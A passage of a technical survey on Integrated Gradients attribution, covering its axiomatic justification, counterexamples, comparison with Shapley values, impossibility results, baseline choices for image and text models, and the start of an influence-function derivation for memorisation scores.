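The second step uses symmetry to select the straight line from all possible paths. For F = x₁ × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it, inside a square of area 1. On the curve x₂ = x₁², these areas are 1/3 and 2/3, although the two features are interchangeable. A path that isn't straight could still split the square into equal areas. The proof therefore constructs a function that changes only on a stretch of the path where one feature is ahead of the other, so the feature that lags there always scores more.

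### Counterexamples and repairs

Both steps have gaps. Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second. Symmetry preservation applies only to features that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so it doesn't constrain the path in other cases. They constructed a path that is straight when two features meet this condition and curved otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (0.5, 1), the path passes through (0.1875, 0.4375) halfway, which is off the straight line. They call this path artificial and see no reason to use it instead of the straight one.

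Guided IG, the variant that chooses its path from the gradients, is a less artificial case. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it also preserves symmetry. The uniqueness proof doesn't cover it, because that proof fixes a path and then constructs a function for which the path violates symmetry, whereas Guided IG's path depends on the function. For the same reason, Guided IG doesn't guarantee linearity. F, G and F + G can each have their own path, so the scores for F and G need not add up to the scores for F + G.

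The gap in the first step is more serious. Friedman's theorem applies to costs that start at zero, vary smoothly and never fall when someone demands more. It also covers only methods that never assign negative shares. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so attribution methods must allow negative scores, which admits methods the theorem excluded.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn give an example with F = x₁ × x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). Their path detours from the baseline up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The product stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 on the second as x₁ moves, and falls back to 0 on the third as x₂ moves, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores −1. The method satisfies all four axioms in the claim. But the negative score for x₂ is absurd, because x₂ has the same value in the baseline and the input, and raising either feature can never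 lower the product. The straight path gives both features a score of 0.

This path is not monotone, because x₂ goes up and then comes down. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if F never falls on any monotone path from baseline to input. With this axiom, the theorem holds for smooth models. The methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and the new axiom are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds a steep enough linear function to F to make it non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem, and then uses linearity to remove the added function. A further result extends this to ReLU networks, provided the paths don't run along creases. In 2022 it was still unknown whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average of path methods, monotone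 or not.

An average of paths is still not one path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved four results that end with Integrated Gradients alone:

| Starting from | These requirements leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance |
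| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and symmetric monotonicity (for ReLU networks, in a form that needs no derivatives) |
| All baseline methods, on analytic (very smooth) functions | A rule for dividing products of powers, and continuity under Taylor approximation |

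Affine scale invariance means that changing units doesn't change the scores. For example, if a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit, the scores stay the same when both the input and the model are converted to Celsius. This closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. When every feature differs between the baseline and the input, a suitable choice of units turns the baseline into (0, 0, ...) and the input into (1, 1, ...). All features then have the same starting value and the same final value, so symmetry forces the path to be straight, and it stays straight when converted back to the original units.

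If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value. Inputs of 1 and 3 must then receive a quarter and three quarters of the total. Under symmetric monotonicity, if F is never steeper in one feature than G is in another, the first feature's score per unit of change can't exceed the second's. The rule for powers divides the value of a product in proportion to the exponents. For x₁² × x₂ at (2, 3), with a baseline of zero, the output is 12 and the scores are 8 and 4.

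These proofs are sound, unlike the 2017 argument, but the added axioms are less compelling than the original six. Proportionality is natural when investors pool identical dollars, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it appears less sensible for a model's features. They doubt that any one method is best for every purpose. Their results are useful in practice because they show users which extra assumption a preference for Integrated Gradients depends on.

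### The Shapley alternative

The 2017 paper notes that the Shapley-Shubik method, the basis of the SHAP software, also satisfies all six axioms. This method switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The uniqueness argument does not rule the method out because it averages over many paths, while Integrated Gradients follows only one.

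The two methods disagree on min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the points (α, 3α). x₁ is the smaller number all the way, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the scores are 1 and 0. For Shapley-Shubik there are two orders:

- If x₁ moves first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ moves, and x₂ is credited with 1.
- If x₂ moves first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₁ moves, and x₁ is credited with 1.

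Shapley-Shubik gives each feature an average of 0.5, because neither has any effect alone, while Integrated Gradients attributes the output to the bottleneck. The 2017 paper calls a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

The example also shows that a small change in the input can completely change the scores from Integrated Gradients, a weakness that none of the axioms rules out. At (1, 1.01) it gives everything to x₁, and at (1.01, 1) it gives everything to x₂, while Shapley-Shubik gives about half to each at both points. More generally, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn prove that in networks with ReLU or max units, the change in the scores can be arbitrarily large relative to the change in the input. If the gradient varies smoothly, there is a limit on how fast the scores can change.

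The main argument for Integrated Gradients over the Shapley method is that it needs less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, far too many to try in every order, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the model. Integrated Gradients usually needs a few hundred. The Shapley method also runs the model on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike any training example, though the points on the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses can have the same fault.

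### Questions that the scores cannot settle

For any method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score near zero does not guarantee that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. People often make both inferences. One study of cancer trials, for instance, took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

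An Integrated Gradients score does not show how a model's output responds to a small change in the input, as models with one feature illustrate. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model P outputs x. Model Q's output rises linearly from 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, so it is also 1 at x = 1. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the change in output from baseline to input, which is 1 for both models. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises P's output and lowers Q's. Nor does a score of 0 mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. If a model's output falls from 0 to −0.1 at x = 0.9 and returns to 0 at x = 1 with a slope of 1, the score is 0 even though the output is still changing at the input.

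The theorem turns this into a statement about guessing. Suppose a user wants to tell models that behave in one way near the input from models that behave in another, such as rising and falling, and sees only the scores. Let r₀ be the probability of a correct verdict on the least favourable model of the first kind, and r₁ the same for the second kind. Then

$$r_0 + r_1 \le 1$$

No way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip, which achieves 0.5 + 0.5. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many, because a linear method scores each feature separately when the model is a sum of single-feature functions.

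The result requires that the baseline lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which it nearly always does, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with freely chosen linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and for them the usual interpretations are correct. For very small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer, but methods that satisfy completeness and linearity can still fail because they also depend on the model's behaviour near the baseline, far from the input.

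Trained networks may behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this in two ways. For the family axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that the sign of the score is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models, given a baseline distribution in a suitable range. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved single features up and down by 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction or the size of the effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method beat chance by much on images. The image tests scored individual pixels, whose separate effects are tiny, so they may understate how well the methods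 work on larger regions.

Another objection is that Integrated Gradients was meant to divide up the difference in output between the baseline and the input, not to describe small changes around the input. The theorem doesn't change that total. This is a fair defence of the method but not of every use of it, because a single score also needn't match the effect of resetting that feature to its baseline. In the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), x₂ scores 0, yet setting x₂ to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. A token with a score of zero may therefore still be necessary for the prediction.

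Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then putting it to the model directly. To find out whether a feature has any effect of size ε within a distance δ, one can run the model at n random points in that range. If the slope never exceeds L, the chance of detecting an effect is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

with no false alarms. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features need about 20,000 runs for over 90%. Searching all the embedding dimensions of a sentence in this way is hopeless, but a narrower question, such as what happens when one particular word is masked, takes a single extra run.

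### Finding the decisive example in a prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is known as in-context learning. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to construct a test with a known right answer. Each prompt contains ten examples, nine of which fit two different rules. For instance, if "aa" becomes "aaaa", the rule may be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. The remaining example, in which "ttt" becomes "ttttt", shows that the rule is to add two, because doubling would give six letters. A good attribution method should give that example the highest score, or at least one of the two highest, since the model has to compare it with another example.

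They ran five tasks of this type and a simple recall task on six Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models to do the tasks, and counted only questions that the models answered correctly. Each example's score was the sum of its token scores. Among the gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients had the lowest accuracy on all six tasks. The simplest method, the size of the gradient for each token, tended to do best, although it satisfies neither completeness nor linearity.

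Ye and colleagues tested a variant of the letter-adding task in which Gemma-2 27B reasoned step by step before answering. Integrated Gradients ranked the decisive example first in 8.9% of cases and in the top two in 22.7%, compared with 10% and 20% for guessing. The size of the gradient reached 12.4% and 37.6%, and gradient times input reached 14.9% and 29.8%. This variant was hard for every method, partly because the model could take the answer from its own reasoning, which received 42.9% of the Integrated Gradients attribution.

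They argue that the result is poor because the path passes through blends of the prompt and an all-zero baseline, and these blends no longer represent the same task. Gradients at these points may have little to do with how the model solves the original task. Using padding tokens as the baseline worsened the results for the smallest Gemma model.

The comparison was not quite even, however. For the other methods, Ye and colleagues scored the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the answer under the competing rule, which isolates what decides between the two. For Integrated Gradients, they scored the right answer alone. By linearity, they could easily have made the test fairer by subtracting the attributions for the competing answer from those for the right one.

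The model also did not always need the decisive example. When the example was removed from the prompt, Gemma-2 2B fell back on a default rule. In a task where the answer is either the letter in a fixed position or the odd one out, it was right 98% of the time when the first rule applied and 0.5% when the second did. Where the default rule is correct, deleting the example changes nothing, so a method that faithfully reports the model's behaviour should not rank the example first. Even deletion, which measures the effect directly, ranked it first in only 50% to 56% of cases on four of the five tasks, and in 92% on the letter-adding task. Integrated Gradients' low scores on those four tasks therefore overstate its errors, but this does not explain why it did worse than a plain gradient on the same questions.

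## Choosing a baseline for a prediction

Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, so the scores depend on both. Completeness holds for any baseline, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one baseline over another. For example, if a classifier's logit is x₁ − x₂, the input (3, 1) gives a logit of 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are 3 and −1. With a baseline of (2, 2), they are 1 and 1. The logit is zero at both baselines and each pair of scores adds up to 2, but the score of x₂ changes sign. Both results are correct, because a value of 1 for x₂ gives a lower logit than a value of 0 but a higher one than a value of 2.

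### The two original criteria

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline where the model's output is near zero. The scores then add up to roughly the whole output, so a user can read them as shares of it without mentioning the baseline. For example, if the output is 0.90 at the input and 0.02 at the baseline, the scores total 0.88. If the output at the baseline is 0.60, they total only 0.30 and don't account for the other 0.60.

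"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) adds a second criterion to the near-zero score, that the baseline should convey a complete absence of signal, because an image full of content can also score zero. For example, someone could imperceptibly adjust the pixels of a microscope photograph until the model's score for "elephant" is exactly zero. If this adversarial image is the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the difference between the two images includes the microscope, and traces of it can appear in the attributions. A black image and an image of random noise both qualify, though black tends to give cleaner visualisations of edges.

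The first criterion needs care when a model has only two classes. Their probabilities add up to 1, so if the probability of "positive" is near zero at the baseline, the model is confidently predicting "negative" and the baseline is not neutral. A neutral baseline has a probability of 0.5 for each class, so the difference between the two logits should be near zero instead. With a thousand classes the problem mostly disappears, because an undecided model gives each class a probability of about 0.001.

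### Black pixels and other image baselines

The formula multiplies each average gradient by x − x′. If the baseline is black, x′ is 0 everywhere, so a black pixel in the photograph scores 0, however steep the gradient. A white baseline has the same effect on white pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts score 0, although the classifier recognises the whale. It also describes a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A patient with a level of zero would be in mortal danger, but against a baseline of zeros, blood sugar would score 0 even if it led the model to predict danger.

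This behaviour is partly intentional, because a missing feature should not get credit. But a black pixel can represent either a missing feature or part of a black object. Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternative baselines on Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier.

| Baseline | Construction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is further away | It contains a lot of information about the original image |
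| Blurred | Replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings | Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so they get little credit |
| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random from the valid range | Pixels that match the noise by chance get no credit |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the image itself | Chance matches also occur, and the user has to choose the amount of noise |
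| Training images | Draw many baselines from the training data and average the scores | The result takes more samples to converge |

Averaging removes the accidents of any one draw and works for the noise baselines too. The general form, called expected gradients, is

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

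Each sample uses a new baseline from the distribution D and a random position on the path from that baseline to the input. For example, suppose a pixel is black, with value 0, and its gradient is always −1, so that darkening it raises the output. A black baseline gives the pixel a score of 0. Baselines of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.5. The scores for the whole image add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. With this method, one chooses a distribution instead of a single baseline, and the training data are a natural candidate.

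Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline can score better when it resembles the test's method of removing pixels. In a second test they removed a box around the centre of the attributions, and every baseline did only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. They did not name a best baseline. They used 500 samples for every method, although a constant baseline needs fewer than a distribution.

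Choosing the baseline that produces the most convincing pictures is also risky. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after encoding the right answer in the brightness of the top left corner. A simple edge detector outlined the digits neatly and looked like a good explanation, but the network relied on the corner. Expected gradients showed this reliance, and the researchers confirmed it by removing the corner.

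### Zero, padding, mask or mean for text

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Four candidates are common:

- the all-zero vector
- the embedding of [PAD], a token that fills up short texts so that a model can process several texts of equal length together
- the embedding of [MASK], which replaces some of the words while a model such as BERT learns to guess them
- the mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary.

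The 2017 paper used the zero vector as its baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, and a vector of length zero is the limiting case. It acknowledges that the zero vector, unlike a black image, is not a valid input. For its translation system, it kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence and set only the other tokens to zero. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* also keeps these markers when it compares all four candidate baselines on a RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, that rates how goal-directed a text is. Keeping the markers preserves the usual input structure, but they then always score zero, even if the model relies on them heavily.

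Enguehard argues for [MASK] over the padding token as the baseline. He says training never adjusts the padding embedding, so it could happen to lie closer to some words than to others. The mask embedding is trained in place of all kinds of words, so ideally it is equally close to every word. He tested both tokens with ordinary Integrated Gradients and with his own method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, on three models and three sets of film reviews. The table gives the log-odds scores from his masking test, where lower is better.

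| Dataset and model | Ordinary, [PAD] | Ordinary, [MASK] | Sequential, [PAD] | Sequential, [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | −0.95 | −1.96 | −1.99 | −2.02 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | −0.73 | −1.44 | −1.35 | −1.62 |
| SST2, BERT | −0.66 | −0.98 | −1.30 | −1.19 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | −0.47 | −1.50 | −2.16 | −1.95 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | −0.50 | −1.35 | −0.86 | −1.37 |
| IMDB, BERT | −0.58 | −1.58 | −1.96 | −2.12 |
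| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.42 | −0.54 | −0.75 | −0.53 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | −0.36 | −0.79 | −0.77 | −0.87 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −0.80 | −1.19 | −1.55 | −1.52 |

A masked baseline improves ordinary Integrated Gradients in all nine settings, and more than doubles the effect on the long IMDB reviews. Its true advantage could be smaller, because a test that masks words may favour a masked baseline, just as a test that blurs the input favours a blurred one.

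The sequential method is much less sensitive to the choice, with one large exception (RoBERTa on IMDB). For each word i, its baseline is the full sentence with only that word masked:

$$\bar{x}^{\,i} = (x_1, \ldots, [\text{MASK}], \ldots, x_m)$$

$$\text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^{\,i}_{ij}) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x}^{\,i} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^{\,i}))}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

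Here j indexes the embedding dimensions. Most of the sentence stays intact, so the replacement token matters less. BERT was also trained on sentences with some words masked, so this baseline is closer to its training data than a sentence made only of masks.

The sequential method loses completeness across the sentence, so its scores need not add up to the change in the model's output. Suppose a review calls a film "dull" and "boring", and either word is enough for the model to give a negative verdict with a probability of 0.9, against 0.1 with neither. Masking one word leaves the probability at 0.9, so both words score 0. Masking both lowers it by 0.8, and ordinary Integrated Gradients with a fully masked baseline distributes that 0.8. With BERT on SST2, Enguehard measured a gap of 4.82 between the total of the sequential scores and the change in output, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary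 method. He also states that the sequential method can treat interchangeable words unequally, but his counterexample fails because if the model treats two positions alike and both hold the same word, masking either one gives the same output and the two scores match.

Running time is another obstacle. Processing 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT took about five days on one graphics card. Using fewer steps reduces the time, and on SST2 ten steps per word still gave a better log-odds score (−1.14) than ordinary Integrated Gradients with 250 steps (−1.00).

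Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, used ordinary Integrated Gradients, with the padding embedding as the baseline, to find which parts of a language model's written reasoning contribute to its final answer. They rejected masking one part at a time because the reasoning is redundant, and removing one part seldom changes the answer if the text after it remains. Training on only the parts they selected improved accuracy by up to 4.7% over training on everything and shortened the output by up to 18%. These gains support the selection procedure as a whole, but only a comparison with other baselines could show whether padding was a good choice.

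### What the model outputs at the baseline

The near-zero criterion is easy to check by running the model on the baseline alone. Sinha Roy and Kundu, whose method follows a path near real words, did this for texts of different lengths.

| Output at the baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

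If the output for a text of 100 tokens is 3.0, the scores add up to 2.93 with the mask and 1.88 with padding. For a single token, the outputs of the two baselines are about equally far from zero. In this test, the mask is close to neutral for longer texts but not for very short ones, so a check at one length doesn't show that a baseline is neutral at another.

Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that padding does worse because training may have changed its embedding. Enguehard gives the opposite explanation, that the padding embedding is untrained and may be the zero vector. Both can be true of different models, depending on how the software treats padding. The practical advice is the same in both cases, and the measurements support it more than either explanation does.

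### A test with planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, judged baselines by planting tokens that determine the label and checking whether the attribution method found them, rather than by deleting words. They enlarged real datasets of film reviews and toxic comments by 20% each with synthetic examples. To make each example, they copied a real text, inserted special tokens at random positions and set the label to match the tokens.

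They used three kinds of shortcut. In the first, a single token gives the label. In the second, a token gives the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens gives the label. Models trained on the mixed data classified almost 100% of a fully synthetic test set correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%, so the models trained on the mixed data must have relied on the planted tokens. Precision is the share of the one or two top-ranked tokens in each text that are planted tokens.

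Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. For each, they varied the baseline, the number of steps (100 or 1,000) and the output to explain (logit or probability). The LSTM has no mask token, so they used its token for unknown words instead. The table shows their results averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Baseline | BERT, logit | BERT, probability | LSTM, logit |
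|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| [MASK] or unknown word | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| [PAD] | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

For BERT with logits, the mask was the best baseline in six of the nine combinations, tied with zero in two, and did worse than padding in one. Padding was erratic. Its precision on SST2 was 0.79 for a single token but 0.14 for an ordered pair. The choice of baseline mattered much less for the LSTM, where zero was slightly better on average.

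The masked baseline lost most of its advantage when the explained output was a probability instead of a logit. Using ten times as many integration steps made little difference, except with probabilities, where it helped with the token that needs a companion. For BERT with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the same results as multiplying a single gradient by the input.

For BERT, ranking tokens by the length of their gradient vector worked better than Integrated Gradients, even with a better baseline. This ranking needs no baseline and had an average precision of 0.98. For the LSTM, Integrated Gradients did better, and gradient length had an average precision of only 0.61. Bastings and colleagues ran each model once, and real shortcuts are less clear-cut than planted tokens, but these differences are large.

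Their experiments also weaken the argument that [MASK] is a good stand-in for a missing word. Developers usually train BERT on general text and then fine-tune it for a task, and the mask token normally appears only in the first stage. For LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results, the token for unknown words gave better precision than [MASK] in almost every configuration. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning includes unknown words but not masks. The mask embedding may therefore be a worse stand-in after fine-tuning than before it.

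### Models with and without a trained mask

Most large language models learn by predicting the next token from all the previous ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x^i \mid x^1, \ldots, x^{i-1})$$

Every earlier token is present in this formula, so training never includes a position whose content is missing. Nothing in training therefore teaches the model an embedding that means "no information here". Enguehard recommends padding for such models, and Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend zero or padding, but these baselines are workarounds. The weak results for Integrated Gradients in *Jacobian Scopes* and in the work of Ye and colleagues came from next-token models with zero baselines.

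A diffusion language model learns differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model of this type from the company Guide Labs. For each training text, the procedure picks a noise level t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with [MASK] with probability t. The model then has to recover the original tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

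M is the set of masked positions and xₜ is the partly masked text. At t = 0.1 about one token in ten is masked, and at t = 1 all of them are. The model therefore learns from texts with any share of their tokens masked, including all of them.

The paper turns this into a condition it calls validity. An explanation that relies on removing something is valid only if training included inputs with that thing removed. Otherwise the change in output may reflect how the model copes with a strange input and not what the removed token contributed. By this standard, [MASK] is a valid baseline for Steerling-8B, and zero vectors in a next-token model are not. The paper's own measure of a token's importance is correspondingly simple:

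$$\alpha_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with token } i \text{ masked})$$

The model has trained on both kinds of text in this formula. The case for Integrated Gradients is weaker because its path also passes through blends of mask and word, which the model has not trained on. For an existing model, the paper cites work by Madsen and colleagues that adds masking during fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than training a new model.

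### A baseline on the decision boundary

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, define a neutral baseline by the model's output rather than by the absence of content. For a classifier with two classes, the baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where each class has a probability of 0.5. It should also resemble the training data. Of the points that meet these conditions, the baseline should be the one closest to the input.

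The last condition concerns the path from the baseline to the input, because gradients are largest where it crosses the decision boundary. If the baseline is far away, the path may cross several parts of a curved boundary, each facing a different direction, and the integral then mixes in gradients unrelated to the input's own class region. Using the nearest boundary point as the baseline avoids this.

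To find boundary points, Morasso and colleagues start from an example b and repeat the step

$$b \leftarrow b + |p(b) - 0.5| \times \gamma^k \times (t - b)$$

Here p(b) is the model's probability at b, t is a random training example of the class opposite to the one the model currently predicts, k counts the steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that shrinks later steps. If p(b) is 0.9, the first step moves b 40% of the way towards t. The steps get smaller as the probability approaches 0.5. Repeating the search gives several boundary points, and the user chooses the one nearest to the input.

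The search located the boundary correctly on four synthetic datasets, the largest of which contained simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, 53 of them informative. All the scores were positive when the baseline was the nearest boundary point, but some were negative with other baselines. Morasso and colleagues treat negative scores as a sign of corruption.

That inference is too strong, because mixed signs may simply mean that some features count against the prediction. In the example of x₁ − x₂ at the start of this section, the baseline (0, 0) is on the boundary and its path to (3, 1) never crosses the boundary again, but one of its scores is negative. The nearest boundary point to (3, 1) is (2, 2), which gives two positive scores because the shortest way from there to the input changes every feature in the direction that favours the class.

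With a boundary baseline, unlike an empty one, the attributions explain why the input is not a borderline case, and anything the input shares with the borderline case gets no credit. This suits medical classification, the application Morasso and colleagues have in mind. A boundary baseline is harder to use for text, because the nearest boundary point in embedding space may not correspond to any sentence.

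### A baseline obtained by unlearning

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, object to choosing a baseline by any fixed rule. A black baseline treats dark pixels as unimportant, and a blurred one treats smooth areas as unimportant, although the model may rely on either. When they changed the brightness or colour saturation of photographs, for example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline missed dark parts of the object, such as a boat's hull. A noisy baseline produces irregular scores for neighbouring pixels.

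They derive the baseline from the model instead, separately for each image:

1. Change the model's parameters θ by one step in the direction that increases the loss on this image most steeply. The changed model has partly unlearned the image.
2. Look for a small change δ to the image that makes the original model respond as the changed model does to the unaltered image. The baseline is x′ = x + δ.
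3. Compute Integrated Gradients from x′ to x with the original model.

In symbols, the first two steps are

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert}, \qquad \delta \approx \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(x;\hat\theta)\,\Vert\,F(x+\delta;\theta)\big)$$

L is the loss and η is the step size. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The limit ε keeps the baseline close to the image. The search takes ten steps and the integral fifteen, so the procedure takes little compute.

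On six ImageNet classifiers, the method did better than Integrated Gradients with a black baseline in most tests. When Choi and colleagues added pixels to an empty image in order of their scores, the average confidence over the whole sequence was 0.56 to 0.71, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 for Integrated Gradients. Small changes to an image, designed to disturb its attributions, left 35% to 41% of the top 1,000 pixels the same, compared with 15% to 26% for Integrated Gradients. Choi and colleagues also correlated the scores of random groups of pixels with the effect of replacing them. The new method usually had the highest correlations, but they were only 0.06 to 0.18.

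The confidence also rose more steadily along the path, partly because the search looks for a nearby baseline with lower confidence. A more serious concern is how close the baseline is to the original photograph. The limit ε was 0.25 for the whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image has the usual 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, this allows a typical change of 0.0006 per value, about a sixth of one grey level. Such a baseline looks the same as the photograph and is close to being the adversarial image that the second original criterion was meant to exclude.

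Choi and colleagues would reply that a baseline only has to look empty by human standards, and that theirs lacks the features the model uses. This position is coherent, but it changes what the scores mean. The scores divide up only the confidence lost between the photograph and its nearly identical copy, so they describe what the model is sensitive to around this image more than what the image contains.

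### A decision procedure

No baseline wins in every comparison, but the evidence is enough for a workable routine.

1. Put the comparison into words. "Why this verdict and not the one for an empty text?" calls for a masked baseline. "Why is this not a borderline case?" calls for a point on the decision boundary, and "How does this image differ from typical ones?" calls for an average over training images.
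2. Pick a candidate that suits the model. For BERT and its relatives, start with [MASK] at every position except the start and end markers, and explain a logit. For a next-token model, treat zero and padding as provisional and compute both. For images, avoid any constant colour that the object might share.
3. Run the model on the baseline alone, at the same length as the input. If the output is not near zero, report the scores as shares of the difference from the baseline and not as shares of the output.
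4. Plot the output along the path from baseline to input.
5. Repeat the attribution with a second reasonable baseline, and rely only on the features that rank highly with both.
6. Mask or replace the top-ranked features directly, preferably with something other than the baseline token.

Several signs suggest a poor baseline. The output at the baseline may clearly favour one class, or shift when only the input length changes. Along the path, the output may rise and fall repeatedly or cross the decision boundary more than once. A feature may score near zero because its value matches the baseline, even though replacing it changes the output. With a noise baseline, the ranking of features may change from one random draw to the next. If it does, the first thing to try is averaging over more draws.

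## Scoring how far a training example is memorised

Scoring a whole training set directly by Feldman's definition takes many training runs. Zheng and Jiang used the SST-2 training set, which has 6,920 film-review sentences, so 100 runs for each omitted sentence would take 692,000 runs. They instead used a single trained model to estimate the effect of omitting each sentence. Their estimate relied on an influence function, a formula from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) adapted to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

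### Deriving the removal score

To derive the score, we reduce a training example's weight in the training loss very slightly, work out how the trained parameters would move, and convert that movement into a change in the model's confidence. Let z = (x, y) be the training example, θ the parameters, and R(θ) the average loss over all n training examples. Let θ̂ be the parameters found by training, which minimise R.

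If the weight of z falls by a small amount ε, the new optimum is

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon,-z} = \arg\min_\theta \big[R(\theta) - \epsilon L(z,\theta)\big]$$

Each example has a weight of 1/n in R, so setting ε to 1/n removes z altogether. At any minimum the gradient is zero. With Δ for the shift from θ̂ to the new optimum, this means

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) - \epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$$

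For a small shift, the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which records how the gradient changes as the parameters move. ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ is a minimum. The second term already contains the small factor ε, so the effect of Δ on it is negligible. This leaves HΔ ≈ ε∇L(z, θ̂), and therefore

$$\Delta \approx \epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

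By the chain rule, the probability P that the model gives to the label y changes by ∇P multiplied by this shift. Dividing by ε, and reversing the sign so that a loss of confidence counts as positive, gives the removal score:

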